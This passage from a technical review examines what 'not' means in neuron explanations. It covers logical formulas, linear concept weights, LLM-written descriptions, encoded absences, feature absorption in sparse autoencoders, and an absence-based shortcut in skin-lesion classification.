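# Negation in explanations of neural network units: logical formulas, linear concept weights and descriptions written by language models

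## What it means to describe a unit, and three senses of "not"

A neural network consists of many small numerical elements connected in layers. Training adjusts the connections until the network does its task well, without anyone deciding what each element should respond to. Interpretability researchers have long tried to give each element a short, readable description, such as "responds to airplanes" or "responds to legal language". An accurate description often needs an exception. For example, an element may respond to water except where the water is blue. Researchers commonly write such an exception as a logical formula, a weighted sum or an ordinary sentence, and the word "not" does not mean the same thing in all three.

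### Units, concepts and probing datasets

Such an element is called a *unit*. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the term for any part of a network that can have its own meaning and whose output for a given input is a single number, called its *activation*. The simplest example is a single neuron. A channel in a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, is also a unit. It slides the same small filter over the picture and produces a coarse map with one activation at each position. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene and found that its unit 150 responds to airplanes. The training data had no label for airplanes, and the closest labels were scenes such as "hangar" and "runway".

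Many neurons are less tidy than that. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual account is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons and reuses each neuron for several features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained on the activations of one layer of the first. Its encoder turns the layer's activations z into a much longer list of features,

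h(z) = ReLU(zW + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild z by adding up one fixed direction per active feature, each in proportion to that feature's activation. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁,

which is the error in the rebuilt vector ẑ plus a penalty on the summed activations of the features. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given input. A layer of 512 neurons became more than 4,000 features in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). More recently He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for a small language model, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time; they penalise the number of active features directly. Each feature has its own activation on each input, so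 it is a unit too, and the same methods of description apply to it.

Describing a unit also requires a vocabulary of concepts. A *concept* is a property with a human name that an input, or part of an input, has or lacks. A *probing dataset* is the set of inputs on which researchers record the unit's activations to explain it, with or without labels for the concepts. The classic probing dataset for images is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from five older datasets for *Network Dissection* (2017). Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes and 234 parts of objects, as well as materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". In text, a concept can be as simple as the presence of a certain word in a sentence.

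### Matching a unit to one concept

Network Dissection, the method of the 2017 paper, gives each unit the single concept that fits it best. For each unit, Bau and colleagues record the activation at every position of every image and find the value that only 0.5% of those activations exceed. They enlarge the coarse activation map to the size of the picture by interpolation and keep the area at or above that value. There the unit *fires*; everywhere else it is silent. This step, *thresholding*, turns the activations into a yes-or-no mask M, which they compare with the mask L of the pixels labelled with a concept. The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

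IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts those in at least one, both summed over the dataset. An IoU of 1 means that the masks coincide, and 0 means that they share no pixels. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label, and the unit is considered a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Pixel masks are a strict test, so that bar is less lenient than it looks. The airplane unit has an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes (under a slightly looser threshold, the top 1%), yet a simple cut-off on its peak activation separates airplane photographs from others with 85.6% accuracy when both groups count equally.

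IoU penalises both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow, while simpler scores can miss one or the other. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with an example that uses whole images in place of pixels. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet". If the score were the share of those three pictures that show the concept, "animal" would do as well as "pet", since all three show animals. If it were the share of the concept's pictures on which the unit fires, "dog" would do as well as "pet", since the unit fires on both dogs. IoU gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

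Exceptions depend on where the mask marks a unit as inactive, and the threshold for that is a convention. Only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations count as active, so a unit with a moderate activation on snow is treated as inactive there. Labels have a similar problem, because a missing label can be mistaken for a missing concept. Not every image in Broden has every type of label, so Bau and colleagues compute each score only over images with at least one label of the same category as the concept.

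### Formulas, weighted sums and sentences

A single concept cannot express an exception. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the thresholding and the IoU but expands the candidate descriptions to include *compositional explanations*, which are logical formulas over concepts built with AND, OR and NOT. For example, it describes unit 483 of an image network as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Such a formula is either true or false at each pixel, so it has its own mask and the IoU can be computed as before.

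Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, object to thresholding a unit's activation because the resulting yes-or-no mask discards how strongly the unit responds. Their *linear explanation* predicts the activation as a number, using a short weighted sum of concepts such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, where "dog" stands for the probability that the picture shows a dog. For one unit, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. An exclusion would appear in this format as a concept with a negative weight.

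The remaining format is a description in words. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote one for each of the 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. The model that writes the description is the *explainer*. It receives *exemplars*, inputs that activate the unit, usually strongly, and describes what they share. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical results. The explainer needs no fixed list of concepts and can use words like "except" or "unless", but somebody has to interpret the description. As Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) remark in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, "explanations often need their own explanations". They propose to read a description as the claim that the unit fires on all the strings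 the description picks out and on no others. Even then, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and they decide that it does.

### A small example

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 inputs. Concept A (say, dogs) is present in 100 of them and concept B (say, snow) in 50, and 5 inputs contain both. A unit has an activation of 1 on the inputs that contain A but not B, and 0 on all the others. This pattern, "A but not B", is an *exclusion*.

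| Inputs | Number | Activation | Prediction of "A" | Prediction of "A AND NOT B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 95 | 1 | fires | fires |
| A and B | 5 | 0 | fires | silent |
| B without A | 45 | 0 | silent | silent |
| Neither | 855 | 0 | silent | silent |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same mask, so thresholding loses nothing here. The explanation "A" and the unit both fire on 95 inputs, and at least one of them fires on 100, so the IoU is 95/100 = 0.95, which is very high by the standards of real units. The explanation also makes the right prediction on 995 of the 1,000 inputs. But its 5 errors all fall in one row, which contains the only 5 inputs where the exclusion makes a difference.

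Adding "AND NOT B" raises the IoU to 1, a gain of 0.05. The size of the gain depends on how often A and B occur together. If all 50 of the inputs with B had also contained A, the unit would fire on only 50 inputs and "A" would have an IoU of 0.50, even though the unit would be the same.

### What "not" can mean

In a formula, "AND NOT B" records a *gap in overlap*, meaning that the unit does not fire where the dataset has the label B. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the NOT reflects an absence of overlap between two masks in one particular dataset, and does not by itself establish that B has any effect on the unit. With pixel masks, "NOT blue" applies only to the pixel in question, so unit 483 can fire on a grey river under a bright blue sky without contradicting its formula.

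*Suppression* is a causal relation. B suppresses a unit if adding B to an input lowers the unit's activation, which Hesse and colleagues call an encoded absence. Showing this requires changing an input, or finding a good substitute for doing so, whereas the gap in overlap can be counted in data already collected. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) divides the literature on single neurons in the same way, into methods that measure how similar a concept and an activation are and methods that test for a causal relation. OpenAI places its own descriptions in the first group. They are "simply describing a correlation", so they could do badly on texts unlike those used to produce them.

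"Causal" can refer to the input's effect on a unit or to the unit's effect on the rest of the network. Bau and colleagues ask whether a unit that activates on trees is a spurious correlation or has a causal role, and they answer by forcing units to zero and observing what the network gets wrong. Huang and colleagues replace a unit's activation with one from another input and check the model's output. Both tests measure the unit's effect on the rest of the network. Suppression is an effect of the input on the unit, so passing either test would not show whether B in the input suppresses the unit.

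The table above establishes the gap in overlap but not whether B suppresses the unit. Suppose that A is dogs, B is snow, and all 5 pictures of dogs in snow were taken at dusk. The unit might respond to dogs in daylight, with or without snow. "A AND NOT B" would still have an IoU of 1, but a dog in snow at noon would activate the unit and prove the formula wrong. The 45 pictures of snow without a dog don't help, because the unit would be inactive without a dog anyway. Only the 5 pictures with both concepts are relevant, and they can't separate the effect of snow from that of dusk. Testing for suppression requires adding snow to a picture of a dog, or removing it, without changing the light.

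A formula without a NOT can also correctly describe where a unit fires but leave out a real causal effect. For example, a unit might have an activation of 3 on dogs and 2 on dogs in snow, with a threshold of 1. Snow suppresses it every time, but the unit still fires on both kinds of picture. The formula "dog" therefore matches the unit's mask perfectly, and adding "AND NOT snow" would make the match worse.

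The last and most superficial sense is a *negating word*, such as "not", "without" or "except". Such words can appear in the input as well as in the description. The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A good description of this feature has to mention negation, but the feature excludes nothing, because the negating word must be present for it to fire. Conversely, an explainer could render "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as "muddy or grey water", which keeps much of the exclusion without using a negating word. Counting negating words in descriptions would therefore be a poor way to count exclusions.

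Even when a description uses "not" to express an exclusion, it can mislead. "Fires on dogs, not snow" might mean that the unit doesn't fire when there is snow in the picture. It could equally mean that the unit responds to the dog regardless of the snow behind it, in which case it should fire on every dog in the dataset. The two readings give the same prediction for 995 of the 1,000 inputs and opposite predictions for the other 5.

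## How networks build units that a concept switches off

The unit in the small example, which fires on dogs except in snow, needs only two connections from the previous layer. The first, with a weight of +1, can come from a unit whose activation is 1 on dogs and 0 otherwise. The second, with a weight of −1, can come from a unit whose activation is 1 on snow and 0 otherwise. ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero.

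| Inputs | Number | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs without snow | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs in snow | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow without dogs | 45 | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | 855 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the same pattern as the example. The weighted sum is the unit's *pre-activation value*. It is lower for a picture with snow but no dog than for a picture with neither, and ReLU removes this difference.

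Hesse and colleagues use this construction to prove that a network can contain a unit that encodes an absence. In symbols, if C is 1 when a concept is present in an input x and 0 when it is absent, and the rest of x stays the same, the unit z encodes the concept's absence in the context of x when

z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0).

The definition depends on x, so a concept can suppress a unit in one picture and leave its activation unchanged in another. Adding snow to a picture of a dog lowers this unit's activation from 1 to 0, but adding it to a picture of an empty street lowers only the pre-activation value.

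Besides the negative weight, the unit needs something that activates it when the suppressor is missing, which Hesse and colleagues call a positive potential. In this example, it comes from the unit's connection to dogs. It could also come from an average over the previous layer or from a bias, a constant that the unit adds to every input. With a bias of 1 and no connection to dogs, the unit would fire on everything except snow.

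In some networks, a concept can lower a unit's output without a negative weight. Suppose snow raises the activation of every unit in the layer except one, and a later step divides each activation by the total. That unit's share then falls, although nothing connects it to snow directly. Language models contain a step of this kind.

### From the fly's eye to a trained network

Neurons in the visual system of the fruit fly respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator expands in the fly's field of view, which produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition separates a predator from an object that is only moving to the right. The standard model of this circuit is the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector.

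Hesse and colleagues reproduced this effect in a small convolutional network that takes two consecutive video frames as input. One channel in the first layer detects left-to-right motion and another detects right-to-left motion. The first output adds the two channels with weights of 1 and −1, so it responds to left-to-right motion only when there is no motion the other way. The second output uses weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and responds to motion in both directions.

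They set those weights by hand, which shows only that such a unit is possible. Their next network learned its weights from 20,000 tiny images, each with 8 to 12 coloured pixels in colours other than green. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network learned to tell the two halves apart. Training gave the "no green pixel" output a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The red and blue pixels, which every image has, supply the positive potential. When Hesse and colleagues added a green pixel to images that had none, the average output fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

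The other output, for "green pixel present", mirrored this arrangement, and red pixels suppressed it. Yet red pixels are equally common in both halves of the data, so they provide no information about the answer. A concept can therefore suppress an output without helping with the task.

### Finding the suppressor

Researchers usually find out what a unit responds to by collecting the inputs that activate it most, or by generating an image that activates it strongly. For the dog unit, this produces pictures of dogs without snow. But those pictures probably also lack kitchens, aeroplanes and thousands of other things, and nothing in them shows that snow is the absence that matters. Collecting more of the top pictures doesn't help, because snow lowers the unit's activation and so keeps pictures that contain it out of the collection.

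Hesse and colleagues propose also searching for the input that gives the unit its lowest pre-activation value. In the table this is snow without a dog, at −1. These 45 pictures help determine whether snow or dusk switches the unit off, but only if their values are read before ReLU. If dusk were responsible, a picture of snow at noon would score 0 instead of −1.

This reading assumes that a negative value means "inactive", as it does with ReLU. Some networks use activation functions that let negative values through, so a unit in them could signal the presence of a concept with a strongly negative value. The inputs with the lowest activations would then show what the unit detects.

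Their other tool adapts *attribution*, a family of methods that divide the credit for an output among the pixels of an input. The score is positive for pixels that raised the output and negative for pixels that lowered it, though many methods discard the sign. Researchers normally compute the attribution of a class on pictures of that class. If a spaniel's snout lowers a network's "Irish setter" output, this will usually miss the effect, because pictures of setters rarely contain a spaniel's snout. *Non-target attribution* computes the "Irish setter" scores on pictures of other classes, including spaniels, where the snout's pixels can get negative scores.

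In both small networks, the ordinary methods found only the source of positive potential, while the two new tools found the right-to-left motion and the green pixel. But neither tool makes the comparison in the definition. Attribution scores are noisy, and a negative score alone does not prove suppression. Removing an object from a photograph also changes the rest of the image, because something has to fill the hole. Hesse and colleagues therefore check the candidates by inserting them into other images.

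They did this for three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activate it most and pasted one of its least activating patches into a corner. Compared with random patches, this had a significant suppressing effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. (Patches showing the concepts that logical formulas negate had no such effect.)

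Those counts probably make suppression look more important than it is. The patches were selected for their low values, and in the first two networks the test averages a channel over the whole picture. A low value in a corner can lower that average even if the channel's response to the main object stays the same.

In a further test on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues pasted eight patches along the border of each correctly classified image, using patches that suppress the most important channel. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When they prevented every unit from rising above its original activation, so that only suppression could change the prediction, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%.

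The clearest examples of suppressors involve similar classes. For one channel that matters for recognising Border collies, the image patches that activate it least include some of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This makes sense because ruling out a Leonberger helps when the choice is between two large furry dogs. Hesse and colleagues selected three of the eight lowest-activating patches to illustrate each channel, but the full sets for two of the three channels show several different concepts.

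### A shortcut that relies on absence

Overlooking a suppressor can cause practical harm. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a network can learn to use the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues built an extreme version in which every benign training image has a patch and no malignant one does. They trained a network on 1,168 such images and tested it on 524 others.

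An existing remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the attribution for the correct class falls on the patch. Hesse and colleagues add the same penalty for the other class:

loss = E(x, t) + λ · ( |A(x, t) P(x)| + |A(x, t′) P(x)| ) / ( |P(x)| + 10⁻⁵ )

E is the ordinary classification error, t is the correct class, and t′ is the other class. A is the attribution for a class, P marks the pixels of the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. In training, patches occur only on benign images, so the first penalty stops the patch from raising the "benign" output, and the second stops it from lowering the "malignant" output. The older remedy has only the first penalty, which was doubled to make the comparison fair.

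| Accuracy on | No penalty | Presence only | Presence and absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions with a patch | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Malignant lesions without a patch | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average of the two groups without patches | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With the older remedy, the network seems largely fixed when the test images have no patches, but accuracy drops from 0.88 to 0.17 when a patch is placed beside a malignant lesion. The network still treats a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, although it no longer treats a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. The second penalty raises accuracy on the patched malignant images to 0.43, a gain several times larger than the variation between training runs.

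Hesse and colleagues conclude that the network is then largely free of the bias, because its average of 0.81 equals that of a network trained without the patches. That seems too generous, since a patch still halves the accuracy on malignant lesions, from 0.88 to 0.43. The network therefore keeps much of its reliance on the absence of a patch. The rise in the average from 0.77 to 0.81 is also barely larger than the spread over five runs. The second penalty did help in other settings. When only half of the training images followed the biased pattern, it raised average accuracy from 0.46 to 0.64 on test images with the pattern reversed. With a vision transformer the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60.

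Somebody who described the "malignant" output from its most activating images would see only lesions, and would have no reason to mention patches.

### Distractors in a language model

In language models, exclusions can arise from competition. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and move information between them with components called *attention heads*. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and adds up the tokens' contributions in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to 1, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others.

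Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for the consequences in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head and tried to explain each of the resulting output features through features of the head's input. Two scores, both computed from the model's weights, connect the input to the output:

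value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here k is an input feature active at some earlier token, and q is an input feature active at the current token. Their directions are d_k and d_q, u is the direction of the output feature, and the three matrices W belong to the head. The value score measures how much k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to k. The attention score measures how strongly q directs the head's attention to k.

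When both scores are high, the output feature fires on the pattern "k, then later q". One feature, for example, fires on "then" after an earlier "If". Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule. An *absence rule* adds a third input feature k′, the distractor, which satisfies two conditions:

attn-score(q, k′) > attn-score(q, k) and value-score(k′) < 0.

The distractor attracts more attention than k does, and it contributes nothing positive in return.

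Their example is a feature that fires at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://". It is active on a cnbc.com address but not on a twitter.com one. The token "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079, while "twitter" has −0.007 and 0.097. The value score for "twitter" is barely negative, so most of the suppression must come from the attention it takes away from "://". Suppose both features are equally active and the head at first attends only to "://", which contributes 0.119. If "twitter" then takes half of the attention, the total falls to (0.119 − 0.007)/2 = 0.056. About 0.06 of the 0.063 drop comes from the reduced attention to "://", and less than 0.004 from the negative score.

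This is the kind of suppression by normalisation that Hesse and colleagues describe in theory. The second condition is therefore stricter than necessary, because a distractor with a value score of zero, or slightly above, would suppress the feature almost as well.

Friedman and colleagues tested the suppression that the scores predict by changing the input. For features in the first attention layer, they found the token that most strongly activates the distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of texts that already contained k and q. The output feature's average activation fell further with each added copy. However, any additional token takes up some attention, so part of the fall may not depend on which token they added.

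Friedman and colleagues give different estimates of how common absence rules are in different parts of their paper. In the abstract, they report them in over a quarter of features in the first layer. In the introduction, they write that over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor, again as early as the first layer. In the results section, they refer to a majority of skip-gram features without naming a layer. The appendix gives the underlying count, which is the percentage of output features in each layer that have a distractor. For each feature, they take the single pair of k and q with the highest product of the two scores and check whether any k′ meets the conditions. The percentage rises in the higher layers, which may explain why a minority in the first layer becomes a majority overall.

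All of these figures count features whose weights make an absence rule possible, but they don't measure how often the rule has an effect. A better measure of that is the share of texts with the pattern "k, then q" that also contain the distractor, which is between 5 and 25%. The dog unit is at the low end of this range, since 5 of its 100 dog pictures contain snow.

### Exclusions created by the sparse autoencoder

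Friedman and colleagues compare their URL feature to *feature absorption*, a known flaw of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the flaw in *A is for Absorption*, where they reported SAE features that appear to track a simple concept but fail to activate on seemingly arbitrary examples of it. The attention head itself produces the URL feature's exclusion, whereas in absorption the SAE may introduce an exception that is absent from the model's own representation of the concept.

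When one concept implies another, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a feature for the second concept that the first switches off. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction h, at right angles and each of length 1. The token "sun" then contains s, and "short" contains s + h. Ideally, the SAE would learn one feature for each direction, and both would fire on "short". But it can instead give the second feature the combined direction s + h, so that this feature fires alone on "short" and the "starts with S" feature stays off. This rebuilds the same vector with one active feature instead of two. If decoder directions must have length 1, the summed activations also fall, from 2 to about 1.41. Training favours this solution because it penalises active features.

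For this to work, the "starts with S" feature must not activate on "short". Encoder weights of s − h ensure this, because they give 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The construction is the same as in the dog-and-snow example, with the first letter as the positive potential and the word as the suppressor. Chanin and colleagues write the resulting feature as NOT "short" AND "starts with S".

They confirmed the account with artificial data made from four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second concept, present in 5% of inputs, appear only alongside the first, present in 25%, and changed nothing else. The feature for the first concept no longer fired when the second was present. The features for the other two concepts, which were still independent, were unaffected.

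In the language model Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S tokens it finds). It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. The model can still spell the word. Feature 1085 points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount in that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

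To measure absorption more widely, they looked for tokens that a simple classifier, trained on the model's activations, labels as starting with a given letter, but on which none of the SAE's features for that letter are active. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other feature, pointing at least slightly in the direction of that letter, was clearly the most important one for the spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more often in larger SAEs and those with fewer active features. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several features together represent the letter or where the main feature is only weakly active. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to some of these cases.

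*SAEBench* describes the typical outcome as one feature for A and another for "B except A", and gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the right tokens. If the feature never fires on a wrong token, the description "starts with S" has an IoU of 0.95, the same as "dogs" in the small example. The exceptions are harder to describe than snow, though, because they may have nothing in common except that each has its own feature. An exact formula might therefore need a separate NOT for every missing word.

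The same flaw appears outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the general feature no longer fired on it. A description such as "female words" would be right for the general feature in the smaller SAE but wrong in the larger one, although both were trained on the same model.

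They address this by training several nested SAEs at once. The first few thousand features must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. A general feature in the first group can't switch off on "Lily" just because a specialised feature in a later group covers it, since the first group has to reconstruct the activations without that later feature. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

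Most of this evidence comes from tests on first letters, which are convenient because the right answer is always known. *Tree SAE* (2026), a newer design that builds a hierarchy into the features, still uses the same test. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), absorption gets worse as SAEs grow, except in the nested design. But on board games, where researchers also know the correct features, that design did no better than the alternatives.

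The same penalty on active features can also remove the features for specific concepts instead of creating exceptions in the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates when representing a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, only by what they share lowers the training loss. When k members are active at once, this saves k − 1 active features, each with a penalty of λ. It also omits the details of all k members, which adds α² to the loss for each, where α is the size of what distinguishes one member from the rest. The total loss is therefore lower once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). *HiPACE* calls this absorption too, but the remaining feature fires on every fruit, so its description needs no exception.

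## How logical formulas come to contain AND NOT

The search for a logical formula adds "AND NOT B" whenever this brings the formula's mask closer to the unit's, regardless of how the exclusion arose.

### Building a formula one concept at a time

Mu and Andreas explained the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. They probed the units with the ADE20k part of Broden, which has 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. Units and concepts have the same kind of masks as in Network Dissection, and the logical operators combine the concepts' masks pixel by pixel. "A OR B" covers the pixels in either mask, "A AND B" covers those in both, and "A AND NOT B" covers those in A's mask but not in B's.

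Testing every formula would take too long. There are about 12 billion ways to chain just three different concepts with these operators, although many are equivalent. Mu and Andreas therefore used *beam search*, which extends only the best candidates found so far:

1. Compute the IoU of every single concept with the unit and keep the 10 best.
2. Extend each of these 10 with every concept in the vocabulary, once with each operator. Compute the IoU of the roughly 33,000 new formulas and keep the 10 best.
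3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length, counted in concepts, and choose the one with the highest IoU.

In the small example, where the unit fires on the 95 pictures of dogs (A) without snow (B), the first two steps give these scores:

| Formula | Inputs covered | Of these, unit fires on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A OR B | 145 | 95 | 0.66 |
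| A AND B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND NOT B | 95 | 95 | 1 |

By itself, B has an IoU of 0 and looks irrelevant. The search still finds it, because step 2 tries every concept as an extension of A.

Mu and Andreas define NOT so that it can apply to any formula, but their search adds one concept at a time, and the formulas in their paper negate only single concepts. This restriction makes no difference for a unit that fires on dogs except in snow or at dusk, since "A AND NOT (B OR C)" means the same as "A AND NOT B AND NOT C". It does matter for a unit that fires on dogs in snow and on dogs at dusk, but not on dogs in snow at dusk. Adding "dog", "snow" and "dusk" one at a time with AND, OR and NOT can't produce a formula for this unit, because "AND NOT snow" also removes dogs in snow at noon, which the unit does fire on.

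### When AND NOT raises the IoU

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, rewrite the IoU in a form that makes the effect of each operator easier to see:

IoU = I / (N + E)

I is the number of pixels that the formula and the unit's mask share, N is the size of the unit's mask, and E is the number of pixels that the formula covers outside it. Suppose that "AND NOT B" removes a pixels inside the unit's mask and b pixels outside it. The new IoU is (I − a) / (N + E − b), which is higher than the old one exactly when

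a / b < I / (N + E).

The ratio of good pixels lost to bad pixels removed must be lower than the current IoU. In the small example, a is 0 and b is 5, so the ratio is 0 and the condition holds.

Adding "AND NOT B" can raise the IoU even if the unit fires on some pictures of B. If the unit also fired on 2 of the 5 dogs in snow, the ratio would be 2/3, and adding "AND NOT B" would raise the IoU from 0.97 to 0.98. If it fired on 3 of the 5, the ratio would be 3/2, and adding "AND NOT B" would lower the IoU. The 45 pictures of snow without dogs don't affect the choice, because only the overlap of A and B counts.

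Real units have much lower IoUs, which makes the condition stricter. At an IoU of 0.95, the unit can fire on up to 49% of the removed pixels. At 0.059, the average for single concepts in ResNet-18, the limit is below 6%. But units don't fire on most of the pixels their labels cover. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) found that units in the same layer fire, on average, on 15% of the pixels of their best single concept. So a concept can qualify for "AND NOT" simply by marking a region where the unit fires much less often than in the rest of the label.

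Scene labels cover the whole picture, so they include many regions that a formula can exclude with "AND NOT". For example, Mu and Andreas report the formula "(highway OR cultivated field) AND NOT sky". Perhaps the unit responds to the ground in these pictures and sky doesn't suppress it. "AND NOT sky" would then only remove an area that the scene labels cover and the unit doesn't respond to.

Conversely, "OR C" raises the IoU when the ratio of good to bad pixels it adds is higher than the current IoU. OR can increase I, while AND NOT can raise the IoU only by reducing E. This probably explains why the search tends to add OR first and AND NOT later, when the formula covers more pixels outside the unit's mask.

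### Ten specialised units and many minor exceptions

Mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to 10 concepts. Some increase was inevitable because a higher limit gives the search more formulas to choose from. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand and judged 88 meaningful; the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to something visual that Broden has no label for, such as vertical rails. The remaining 10 had formulas of the form "L₁ AND NOT L₂". Mu and Andreas call this *specialization* because the unit detects a narrower version of a labelled concept.

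Mu and Andreas's main example of specialization is unit 483, whose formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The exclusion raises the formula's IoU only from 0.15 to 0.16, but some evidence suggests that the colour matters to the network. The unit contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture of one blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". The same happened in several other networks trained on the same photographs. This test changes the input, as a test of suppression should, but it measures the network's prediction instead of the unit's activation. The blue water could have changed the prediction through other units.

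Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with up to 10 concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. It lists bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and four similar places, followed by "AND NOT football field AND NOT railing". Mu and Andreas read this as a detector of sports fields other than football fields. However, the list already leaves out "football field", so "NOT football field" only affects pixels that have both that label and one from the list, such as, perhaps, grass labelled "pitch" in a picture of a football field.

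Mu and Andreas don't report how often each operator appears, but their appendix prints the formulas of units 0 to 39 without selection. Counting them gives:

| Operator | Formulas of up to 3 concepts | Formulas of up to 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| AND | 1 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| AND NOT | 3 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

La Rosa and colleagues also found that most formulas join their concepts with OR when limited to three concepts. With that limit they measured a mean IoU of 0.08, so about half of the improvement over single concepts comes before AND NOT becomes common.

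Most of the later exclusions raise the IoU very little. Unit 0 responds to counters and similar surfaces, and its three-concept formula has an IoU of 0.106. The longer formula adds two more places and excludes desks, tables, home offices, bottles and drawers, which brings the IoU to 0.107. For unit 20, the best single concept is "house", but its longest formula contains "AND NOT house". By that point the formula also includes motels and hunting lodges, and removing the pixels labelled "house" improves the match. Mu and Andreas sort these 40 units into the same categories they use for their random sample, and classify none as specialization. An AND NOT in a long formula is therefore much more common than a unit characterized mainly by an exclusion.

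### Exclusions in a model that compares sentences

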